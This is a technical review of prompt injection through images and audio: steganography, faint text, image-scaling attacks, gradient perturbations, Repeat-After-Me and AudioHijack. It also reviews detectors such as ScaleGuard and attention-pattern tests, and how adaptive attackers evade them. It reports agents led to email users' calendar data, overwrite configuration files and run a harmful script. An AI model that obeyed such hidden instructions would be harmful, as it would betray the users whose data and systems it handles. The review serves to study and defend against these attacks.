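*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, July 2025) reports that models follow instructions hidden in images by steganography. The study hid 200 short prompts using a form of least-significant-bit (LSB) embedding, changes to discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients, a neural network, or all three together. The combined method succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time across eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 14.8 per cent, and MiniGPT-4 the highest, at 36.8 per cent.

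Pathade used a broad criterion for success, comparing the answers with the hidden prompts by keywords and similarity of meaning. The lowest of the three levels of success is a subtle influence that only careful analysis reveals. If a hidden prompt told the model to list the names in a document, for example, an ordinary summary that contained names could count as a success even if the model had not read the hidden prompt.

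To rule this out, one would need to know how often answers about untouched images meet the same criterion, and Pathade doesn't appear to report this. The closest comparison is a set of 40 harmless hidden prompts, with a rate of 2.1 per cent. These have different keywords from the harmful prompts, so their rate doesn't measure how often the harmful ones match by accident. The low rate is also strange, because models that could read hidden text would presumably follow a harmless request at least as often as a harmful one.

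Other results in the study are hard to reconcile with models reading hidden text:

- Visible text written over the image succeeded only 8.2 per cent of the time, a third of the rate for hidden text.
- MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP were among the most vulnerable models, with rates of 36.8 and 31.2 per cent. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, found that both fail to recognise even black text on a white background.
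- Pathade attributes the combined method's result to the three techniques helping each other. Separately they reached 18.9, 22.7 and 31.8 per cent, so the combination did worse than the best of them and almost exactly as well as their average.

The neural network did best. Pathade trained it on features of the target models, so it may have succeeded by producing ordinary adversarial perturbations instead of readable text.

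The claim that people can't see the changes also has a problem. In a test with 150 participants, 54.2 per cent of the answers were right (95 per cent confidence interval 51.4 to 57.0). Pathade writes that this does not differ significantly from the 50 per cent expected from guessing (p = 0.089), but the interval excludes 50 per cent. Its half-width of 2.8 points implies a standard error of about 1.4, which puts the result nearly three standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.003. Either the interval or the reported p-value must be wrong. If the interval is right, people did slightly better than guessing.

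Pathade's detection results also probably understate how easily the images can be detected. The neural detectors were right only 48 to 58 per cent of the time, probably because they were weak. Pathade's images had an average PSNR of 38.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of three steps in every value. The best detectors in Sun and colleagues' benchmark found nearly all of the images at 44 decibels, where the changes are smaller.

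All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so even a sound result would be poor evidence about current ones. There is currently no good reason to believe a model can read text from a conventional stego image. Attackers have done better with signals that the model's normal processing preserves.

### Faint text

Current models read text in pictures well because people use them for receipts, forms and screenshots. An attacker can exploit this by writing an instruction in almost the same colour as the background, so that the user overlooks it but the model may still read it.

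In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4-turbo with photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They added text instructing the model to output a meaningless string instead of describing the picture. They first used bright purple text that anybody could see, which worked 73 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the wording.

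Making the text harder to see reduced these rates. With bright purple text, none of 800 attempts succeeded at the smallest of five font sizes, and 303 did at the largest. When Nagaraja and colleagues matched the colour of each letter to its background, success rates ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. Using one colour for the whole text, close to the average of its surroundings, worked best, with success rates of up to 64 per cent.

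These figures come from a test that was easy for the attacker, because Nagaraja and colleagues sent the picture without a user's question, so the hidden instruction was the only request the model received. GPT-4-turbo is also several generations old. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a real question about each picture. They lowered the contrast of a clearly visible line of text until it nearly matched the page. The attack's success rate fell from 47 per cent to zero on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85 to 77 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A defender therefore can't assume that a newer model will overlook faint text.

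The obvious detector is a program that searches the picture for text. It works best on a copy with stronger local contrast. Suppose the brightness of a plain wall ranges from 118 to 130, and the letters are 10 steps brighter than the paint around them. Stretching this range to run from 0 to 255 multiplies all differences by about 21, which makes the letters more than 200 steps brighter than the paint. In a patch of leaves with values from 40 to 200, stretching multiplies differences by only 1.6, so letters that were 10 steps brighter than the leaves around them become 16 steps brighter.

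Text might be harder to detect among leaves, as LSB matching is, but it is also harder for the model to read there, so Nagaraja and colleagues chose large, even areas. This helps the warden, because the attacker has to write where the stretch works best. The minimum font size also helps. Alice can scatter her 160 changed pixels over a million, but letters consist of connected strokes, which a text reader can recognise without knowing how the attacker chose their colour.

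Finding text in an image doesn't prove there is an attack, because many photographs contain signs and labels. Text that only shows up after a contrast stretch is more suspicious, since most people who put words in a picture want others to read them. But pale watermarks on stock photographs and writing that shows through from the back of a scanned page can be just as faint. The warden therefore has to check what instructions, if any, the text contains. His text reader may also miss text that the model can read, so the safest choice would be to search with the same model.

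### Text that appears only after downscaling

In an *image-scaling attack*, the instruction becomes legible only when software shrinks the picture for the model, whereas faint text is already present in the picture that the user sees. Xiao and colleagues described such attacks in 2019, when the aim was to make a classifier recognise a different object. Quiring and colleagues analysed the cause and proposed a defence in 2020.

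The simplest case is *nearest-neighbour* scaling, which shrinks a picture by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest. If the sides shrink by a factor of four, it keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who sets these pixels controls the whole small picture while leaving 94 per cent of the large one unchanged. Someone looking at the large picture sees each kept pixel blended with its 15 neighbours, so a pixel that is 160 steps too bright makes the area only 10 steps brighter.

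Other methods combine several pixels, sometimes with unequal weights. Bicubic scaling computes each new pixel from a square of 16 old ones. If the new pixel falls in the middle of the square, the four inner pixels have a weight of about 0.32 each, and the other twelve have weights near zero, some of them slightly negative. Changing the inner four is then enough to control the new pixel. Plain averaging gives each of the 16 pixels a weight of 1/16. Many programs also smooth a picture before shrinking it, which similarly limits the influence of any single pixel.

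In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent service Genspark. In the command-line case, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the text that appeared after scaling made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

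The attack also required a careless configuration, in which the tool had access to the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects applications, and the default settings approved every such action without asking the user. Trail of Bits had to work out each product's scaling method before choosing a suitable picture. The demonstrations prove that the attack is possible, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

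Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured a different version. They used an image generator to produce finely textured scenes, such as dense foliage, woven fabric or reptile scales, in which broad areas of light and dark form letters. The texture disguises the letters at full size, but shrinking the image averages the texture away. The method doesn't depend on a few influential pixels, so it can also work when the image is shrunk by plain averaging.

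They made 300 pictures and showed them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after shrinking. The results depend heavily on the smaller size:

| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
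| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

These images would therefore rarely work against a vision-language model that takes pictures at 336 by 336 pixels or more. The main danger is in systems that pass thumbnails to the model. Zhao and colleagues also asked the models what text they could see, so the test measures whether a model reads the hidden text, not whether it obeys it. They don't claim that people would miss the letters, and somebody who stepped back from the screen might well notice them.

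The models rarely acted on the text. Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages and tested two agents that operate a browser for a user. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent in the baseline, but took a harmful action in only 4.0 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.7 to 3.7 per cent. In 300 cases, these are increases from 7 to 12 harmful actions for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o, which could easily arise by chance.

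Scaling attacks have an obvious weakness, which is that the picture changes its content when its size changes. A warden can test for this directly. To find text that relies on influential pixels, he shrinks the picture once by the model's own method and once by averaging. Take a square in which 15 pixels have the value 40 and the one that nearest-neighbour scaling keeps has the value 200. Nearest-neighbour scaling gives 200, and averaging gives

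(15 × 40 + 200) / 16 = 50.

A gap of 150 steps is normal at a sharp edge or in a few strands of hair, but it is not normal for thousands of such gaps to form letters.

This comparison would miss the textured scenes, because their letters appear with both methods. The warden has to compare small copies with the full-size picture instead. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called ScaleGuard that does so. It has a model read one copy at 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, made at three sizes with three scaling methods, and rejects the picture if text that is absent at full size appears consistently in the small copies. (An image tuned to a single scaling method might show its text in too few of the nine copies to trigger an alarm, so it makes sense to run both checks.)

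On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced successful attacks from 43 to 17. Zhao and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the detector for one round of retraining. On 40 new images, the detector still reduced successful attacks from 17 to 6, although it rejected 28 per cent of the attack images instead of 40 per cent.

The detector raised no false alarms on 70 clean images in the first test or on 40 in the second. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7 per cent, far too high for a service that checks millions of pictures. The clean images also came from matched scenes, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the detector needs a broader test. It reads each picture ten times, so a busy service would need a lot of computing power to run it.

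Ordinary filters had almost no effect on the attack in this test. It succeeded 68 per cent of the time without a defence and between 67 and 69 per cent after averaging, median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring or random masking, probably because all of these preserve broad areas of light and dark.

Trail of Bits recommends that a service refuse pictures above a certain size instead of shrinking them or, if it does shrink them, show the user exactly what the model receives. Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture, so its users could not see the hidden text. Trail of Bits considers it even more important to prevent text in a picture from starting a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

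### Perturbations computed from the model

An attacker who has a copy of the model doesn't need to write letters at all. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, searched for a change δ to an image *x* that makes the model give a chosen answer *y*. In simplified notation, they minimised

L(*x* + δ) = −Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*,

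where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model writes the *i*-th piece of the chosen answer after the pieces before it. Suppose that the answer has ten pieces and the model at first gives each a probability of 0.01. The sum is then 46, and the chance of getting the whole answer is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. When every probability has risen to 0.99, the sum is 0.1 and the chance is 90 per cent. The model's gradients show how each pixel value affects the sum, so a program can lower it in many small steps.

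Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried a simpler method, writing the instruction on the picture, but the two models they used, LLaVA and PandaGPT, did not follow text in images. They also considered making the picture's vectors equal to those of the written instruction. This is difficult because the image encoder and the language model were trained separately, and in general no picture produces vectors close to those of a given text. Matching the vectors would also erase the picture's real content, so the model could no longer answer questions about it.

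The perturbation made the model begin its first answer with the attacker's instruction. A chatbot processes the whole conversation before each new answer, so the instruction influences everything that follows. In one example, LLaVA talked like a pirate for the rest of the conversation and still described the picture correctly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not report success rates. They put no limit on the size of the changes and did not try to make them invisible. The attack is also easy to notice because the user can read the instruction in the model's first answer.

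Zhang and colleagues removed this weakness with what they call *self-interpreting images*, which make the model answer the user's questions sensibly but with a slant chosen by the attacker. For instance, if a user asks whether a price chart suggests buying a stock, the model describes the chart correctly but reaches an optimistic conclusion because of the perturbation.

To make such an image, they had ChatGPT write questions about a picture and answers with the desired slant. They used 40 per cent of these pairs to compute the perturbation and the rest to test whether the image worked on new questions. The method builds on *soft prompts*, which are lists of numbers that steer a language model like a written instruction but don't correspond to any words. Normally only someone who runs the model can insert them. But the language model also receives pictures as lists of numbers, so an attacker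 can approximate a soft prompt by adjusting the pixels.

Zhang and colleagues used altered images to try to steer MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP toward twelve aims, including expressing positive or negative sentiment, showing political bias, switching languages, and inserting spam or a web address. The images steered the models about as well as written instructions did, and sometimes better. For example, an image made LLaVA answer in French or Spanish when a written request did not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the alterations bring back abilities of the underlying language model that later training had suppressed.

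A text search finds nothing in such a picture, and the answer contains no suspicious sentence either. The warden can instead look for the perturbation. If the attacker moves every value by up to 8 steps, the squared error can be 128 times that of full LSB replacement. A detector trained on examples of the same attack would probably find most of these images, though, like other detectors, it would be less reliable on unfamiliar methods and covers.

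These perturbations depend on how a particular model processes pictures, which gives the warden another way to detect them. Hu and colleagues used three publicly available image encoders to compute changes of up to 8 steps that made commercial models mistake one object for another. When they tuned the changes to GPT-4o's way of resizing, the attack succeeded on 86.5 per cent of images with GPT-4o but on only 4.5 per cent with Claude 3.7. Tuning them to Claude 3.7 instead raised the success rate on that model to only 18.5 per cent. A warden could therefore put the same question to two different models and examine the image more closely if their answers disagree. Comparing answers is easy when the models are naming an object, but much harder when they are recommending a stock, because the tone of their recommendations often differs even for unaltered pictures.

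### When the attacker can't see inside the model

Making a model name the wrong object is much easier than making it carry out a specific action. Chen and colleagues tested the harder task under realistic conditions, in which the user asks a real question about a document and the attacker controls only the image. The attacker can send pictures to the model and see its answers but has no access to its weights. In one test, the attacker tries to extract a personal detail that the model has been told to keep private. In another, the attacker tries to make the model call a particular software tool with exactly the right arguments.

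They compared their method with three that compute perturbations from other models and with a plain-language instruction written on the image. The table shows how often each produced the right tool call.

| Model | Perturbation, best of three methods | Plain written instruction | Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 18% | 85% |
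| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 24% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perturbations failed almost completely, even with no limit on their size. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model has so many possible outputs. To fool an object classifier, an attacker has to push the image into one of the available categories, of which there may be a thousand. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of words can write 10<sup>100</sup> sequences of 20 pieces, and a tool call with one wrong character does nothing. Small differences between models can therefore ruin an attack that works perfectly on the model used to compute it.

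Their own method, Repeat-After-Me, adds a visible line of text to the picture rather than a perturbation, and optimises the wording. The line presents the attacker's text as the way the answer should begin, so the model can write that text and still answer the user's question. Showing the exact output raised the average success rate on the first attempt from 8.7 to 31.7 per cent. A second language model then revised the wording in response to the target's answers, for up to 1,600 attempts per picture.

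Personal details were easier to extract than tool calls, with success rates of 90 per cent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99 per cent on both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lines optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes worked on the other models too, producing the right tool call in 20 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a simulated version of OpenClaw, an assistant that takes requests through chat services such as Discord and wraps messages from strangers in warnings. A message combined with an optimised picture made GPT-5.5 overwrite the assistant's configuration files in 90 per cent of cases, while messages without a picture never did. When they repeated the attack once on a real installation, the assistant downloaded and ran a harmful script.

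A person who looks at the picture can see the added line. The attack relies on nobody looking, which is a fair assumption for an agent that processes documents on its own. The defender's problem is then to tell an instruction from ordinary text, because a form or an invoice legitimately contains phrases that tell the reader what to do. Chen and colleagues tried seven defences on the pictures they had optimised for tool calls:

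| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Telling the model to treat images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Telling it to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression at low quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding a transcript without detected injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
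| The same, with a warning about other text in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding a full transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the instructions in more than half of the pictures. A full transcript labelled as untrusted helped more than one from which another model had removed suspected injections. This may be because the target model still received the original picture, including any text removed from the transcript.

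These figures favour the defender, because Chen and colleagues optimised the pictures against undefended models and did not revise the wording for each defence. The test may favour the attacker in one respect, because the picture was part of the user's own message. They expect the attack to work less well when a tool fetches the picture, since developers train models to give material from tools less authority, but they did not test this.

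## Sound that an audio-language model takes as instructions

Attacks through sound are older than audio-language models. The first targets were phones and smart speakers, which turn speech into text and carry out any command they recognise in it.

### Commands for speech recognisers

A speech recogniser first reduces each short window of sound to a few numbers that describe the rough shape of its spectrum. Very different sounds can produce almost the same numbers. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, used this to make sounds that people hear as noise but devices recognise as speech. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) points out that the numbers are virtually identical with or without an attack. A detector that receives only these numbers therefore has almost no evidence of an attack, so it needs to examine the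 sound itself.

Anybody in the room can still hear the noise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, avoided this by sending commands as ultrasound, above the 20-kilohertz limit of human hearing. Devices filter out such frequencies, but only after the microphone has picked them up, and a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound. For an input *s*, the output is roughly

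*A s* + *B s*²,

where *A* and *B* depend on the microphone. The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency *f* and varies its strength with the voice signal *v*, so that *s* = (1 + *v*) cos(2π*ft*). The square of this contains a slowly varying part,

½ (1 + *v*)² = ½ + *v* + *v*²/2.

The filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves *v*, as if somebody had spoken the command aloud.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. The greatest distance at which it worked ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres, depending on the device. Louder background noise made the attack less reliable. A smartwatch carried out the command "turn on airplane mode" every time at office noise levels, but only 30 per cent of the time at street noise levels.

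The term *v*²/2 distorts the voice, which can reveal the attack. For instance, a pure tone at 400 hertz gains an overtone at 800 hertz with up to a quarter of its strength. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate recovered ultrasonic commands from ordinary recordings, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly. Only seven were ordinary recordings, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 35 per cent. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes another detector, EarArray, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. The most direct remedy is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound, and the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well.

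A command can also be hidden inside an existing recording, which neither of these methods does. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this by adding a perturbation computed from the gradients of DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. They chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech produced the chosen text exactly every time. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 decibels below that of the recording. In a recording that peaks at 10,000 steps, this is a change of up to about 280 steps, far more than LSB replacement makes but still hard to hear under speech.

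DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters a second, so Alice's 40-character instruction would need at least 0.8 seconds of audio. Carlini and Wagner reached this limit with a louder perturbation, though still about 18 decibels quieter than the recording. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, or speech as silence.

Random noise too weak to affect the transcript of a normal recording was enough to stop these perturbations from working. Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation survive noise by making it about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression took about 15 decibels, or roughly six times the amplitude. None of their recordings still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

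Other researchers made the perturbations harder to hear. According to *Disappeared Command* (2022), a perturbation usually has to be much larger in sound than in images, so simply limiting its size doesn't hide it well enough. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) instead used the hearing thresholds from MP3 encoding to put the changes where louder sounds mask them. This made them much less audible, although the test fed the files straight into the recogniser. In 2019, Qin and colleagues presented a version meant to be both robust and imperceptible.

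Several detectors for such attacks compare transcripts. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one that transcribes part of a recording separately and checks the result against the transcript of the whole, and another that compares transcripts from several recognisers. WaveGuard, from 2021, distorts the recording slightly, transcribes it again and compares the two transcripts. For example, the distortion might change one character in a 40-character transcript of a genuine recording, but 30 characters in a transcript of the same length from a doctored recording, as the text reverts to what the speaker really said. The character error rates would be 2.5 and 75 per cent, so even a crude threshold would separate them.

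### What changes when there is no transcript

An audio-language model that takes sound directly can answer without producing a transcript that the warden could check, and two good answers to the same question may share few words. Many of these models also interpret music and background sounds, so the signal doesn't have to imitate speech.

Attacking an audio-language model also differs from attacking a speech recogniser, where the attacker controls the whole input and knows the exact output to aim for. The user of an audio-language model adds a request that the attacker can't see, and that request affects every word of the answer. A perturbation computed for "transcribe this meeting" may fail when the user asks who is speaking.

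Injected instructions can be less effective when spoken than when written. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, converted untrusted text into synthetic speech and left the trusted instructions as text. The share of successful injections fell from 27.3 to 1.3 per cent for GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5 to 15.8 per cent for Qwen3.5 Omni plus. The different formats may have made it easier for the models to separate trusted instructions from untrusted material. The study does not recommend this as a defence on the basis of one experiment, partly because speech synthesis adds cost and delay. The attacker used fixed wording and ordinary speech, so the result doesn't apply to sound optimised against the model.

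An attacker may not need access to the language model to optimise the sound. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio by changing the vectors that its audio encoder produces. They report consistently high success with a single perturbation across different recordings and speakers. If several products use the same encoder, an attacker with a copy of it may therefore be able to attack them all.

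### AudioHijack

The most thorough study of this threat is AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues published in April 2026. The attacker can change only the recording, and needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one because the method uses gradients to compute the changes.

The perturbation makes the model include an instruction in its own answer, as in the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had to solve three problems to make this work reliably.

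Some audio-language models turn sound into discrete tokens by matching it to the nearest entries in a codebook. A small change to the recording usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient is zero, as it is with JPEG rounding in HiDDeN's training. Chen and colleagues used a similar remedy, replacing the choice of a single entry with a weighted mixture of entries when calculating which way to change the sound.

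The recording also has to work with requests the attacker has never seen. Chen and colleagues therefore computed each perturbation over many requests at once. They also found that in failed attacks, the user's request drew the model's *attention* (the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the input contributes to the next word) away from the recording, so they rewarded perturbations that made the model attend to the recording whatever the user asked. On one model, recordings computed for a single request succeeded with new requests 18 to 65 per cent of the time, while those computed for many requests succeeded more than 77 per cent of the time.

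The user must also not notice the changes. Added noise tends to sound electronic, so Chen and colleagues shaped their changes like reverberation. A room adds many faint, delayed copies to a sound, and their strengths depend on the walls and furniture. Echo hiding uses one such copy to encode a bit. AudioHijack adjusts a whole pattern of copies and keeps it close to a real room's, so the result resembles an ordinary recording made in a room with an echo.

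The study tested 13 openly available models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The aims of the attacks included making the model claim it heard nothing, refuse a harmless request, repeat a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, change its persona or misuse a tool. Average success ranged from 79 to 96 per cent on requests that were not used to compute the perturbation.

SpeechGPT resisted the attacks much better than the other models, following the attacker in only 15 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the attacker's aim. It represents sound with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, while the other two models that rely on discrete tokens have more than 16,300 each. Chen and colleagues think the small vocabulary leaves an attacker too few ways to adjust the input.

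Three of the models could use tools. Attacks designed to make them read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker succeeded 95 per cent of the time on Ultravox, 83 per cent on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59 per cent on Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Mini often prompted the user to confirm before it sent the email, which explains much of the difference.

The altered part can be short compared with the whole recording. With 15 seconds of altered sound in a one-minute clip, the smallest model gave the false answer that it heard nothing in 97 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 58 per cent in a ten-minute clip, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89 per cent. A warden who checks only an extract of a long meeting could easily miss the altered part.

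Chen and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but their evidence comes from measurements, and they ran no listening test. The difference signal was about 29 decibels weaker than the speech, or roughly one twenty-ninth of its amplitude. They measured it against a version of the recording to which they had already added normal reverberation, so the figure leaves out the reverberation itself. A listener who knows the original might notice the reverberation, but someone hearing the recording for the first time has nothing to compare it with and probably wouldn't find a slight echo suspicious.

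### Moving the attack to commercial agents

Chen and colleagues also sent doctored recordings to three commercial voice agents through their programming interfaces. For each aim, they selected 50 recordings that had worked on a local model. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini had direct local counterparts. For Voxtral Small, they used recordings made on Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model.

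| Aim | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Repeat a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Change persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures are higher than they would be for untested recordings, because every recording had already worked locally. The attack still transferred to the agents and made them carry out unauthorised actions, even though Chen and colleagues did not know exactly how the agents' prompts described the tools. They reported the weakness to both companies.

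The results for Voxtral Small support Ziv and colleagues' point about encoders. A shared encoder was enough to transfer a good part of the attack, but not to deliver an exact web address reliably. Chen and colleagues report that the attack still transfers poorly between unrelated families of models, and they tested none of the large closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A company that keeps its encoder private and doesn't release a related model therefore makes this particular attack much harder.

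### Tests for a doctored recording

Warning the model in its prompt about hidden instructions, with examples, had little effect on most of the attack's aims. Chen and colleagues then tried four ways of detecting the attack.

In *self-reflection*, the model receives the user's request and its own answer and checks whether the answer reflects an injected instruction. This method caught 28 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of clean cases. If one recording in 1,000 is doctored, those rates produce about 143 false alarms for every attack caught.

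The test detects openly malicious answers more often, but it almost never detects a false refusal or a false claim that the recording is empty. This is hard to avoid because the test uses only text. "The audio is empty" is a reasonable answer when the audio is empty, and only the recording can show whether it is.

*Masking audio tokens.* The warden hides part of the recording from the model and measures how much the probabilities of the possible next words change. The measure is the sum of the relative entropies between the two sets of probabilities, calculated in each direction. Suppose the model first gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If masking changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, the measure is about 0.02 nats. If it changes them to 0.5 each, the measure is about 0.88 nats.

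Earlier work had found adversarial recordings to be brittle, so masking should affect them differently from innocent ones. The results partly supported this, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.85 that was higher when the warden masked less. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, each was 21 to 36 per cent, so even in the best case the warden would flag about one innocent recording in five. Chen and colleagues attribute the limited success to the model's excessive confidence in the doctored sound, which reduces the effect of hiding part of it.

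The *signal distortion* test adapts WaveGuard. The warden rounds the samples more coarsely, resamples the recording, filters it or rebuilds it from a simple model of speech. Character error rates can't be compared without a transcript, so Chen and colleagues again measured the change in word probabilities. All four distortions gave an AUC below 0.6, not much better than guessing.

They see two likely reasons. First, a pattern of echoes spreads across the spectrum like the sound it copies, so mild distortion doesn't remove it as it does fine noise. Second, the word probabilities are an unstable signal, since distortion can also change them for a harmless recording. WaveGuard was designed for speech recognisers, and this result doesn't show that it fails with them.

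*Attention patterns.* The last test uses the model's internal attention weights. Each layer contains several *heads*, which compute separate sets of these weights. For every head, the warden measures how much attention the words of the answer give to the recording and subtracts how much they give to the user's request. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer would yield 1,024 differences. A simple classifier then uses these differences to separate normal patterns from suspicious ones.

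This worked far better, with a precision of 0.98 (98 per cent of the flagged recordings were doctored) and a recall of 0.93 (the test caught 93 per cent of the doctored recordings). It works because it measures the model's attention, and the attack can only succeed if the recording draws that attention away from a request the attacker doesn't know.

Chen and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows about the test and tries to evade it with an attack that draws less of the model's attention. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed about 31 per cent of attacks instead of 7. The attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points.

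| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Catches 28% at 4% false alarms | Many injected answers look reasonable as text |
| Masking tokens | AUC 0.71–0.85 | The model stays confident in the doctored sound |
| Signal distortion | AUC below 0.6 | The echoes survive mild distortion |
| Attention patterns | Precision 0.98, recall 0.93 | The attack has to attract attention |
| The same, adaptive attacker | Precision 0.90, recall 0.69 | A weaker pull still works |

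Even the first attention result would mean many false alarms in a busy service. If half of the test recordings were doctored, a precision of 0.98 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. At that rate, if only one recording in 1,000 were doctored, about one alarm in 21 would be true. Only somebody who runs the model can read its attention weights, and the test needs the words of the answer, so an agent would have to wait for the test result before acting on the answer. The adaptive attacker in the experiment made just one simple adjustment. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could optimise against it directly, and nobody has yet reported how well the test would detect such an attack.

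Another detector, VoiceShield Guard, addresses jailbreaks instead. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested it on ten open models. The strongest attack repeatedly alters the sound of a harmful spoken request until one version gets through. The guard cut this attack's success rate from 45.8 to 9.8 per cent, while a warning in the prompt cut it only to 44.1 per cent. The guard also made the models less useful, raising BRR, the study's measure of lost usefulness, from 0.171 to 0.307. A guard against jailbreaks can look for harmful requests, but an injected order to send an email may be harmless in itself and wrong only because the user didn't give it.

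### Commands played over live speech

AudioHijack alters a recording before anybody uploads it. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examines an attacker who plays a command near a device while its owner is talking to it. This attacker needs no copy of the model. The owner's voice can drown out the command, or the model may follow the owner instead, so Liu and colleagues amplified the hidden speech and worded it like an update to the current task.

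One study tested ten ways of disguising a spoken command on 11 models in a simulated environment with more than 50 tools. Some methods used ultrasonic or very high frequencies, others distorted the speech until it resembled noise, and others used a foreign language, a dialect or unusual speed. Averaged over all models and methods, the attacks succeeded 49 per cent of the time.

| Disguise | Average success | After the CADV detector |
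|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, as in DolphinAttack | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Noise texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Whispering | 5.8% | 0.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69.1 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27.0 per cent. But without any attack, Flash-Lite completed only 42 per cent of its users' requests, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite may appear resistant simply because it often fails to understand or carry out instructions, whoever gives them.

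The attacks also interfered with the owner's own requests. Models completed 76 per cent of these requests without an attack and 25 per cent during one, and did worst when the two voices overlapped most. An owner who asks for a weather report and doesn't get it has some reason to be suspicious, even if they heard nothing strange.

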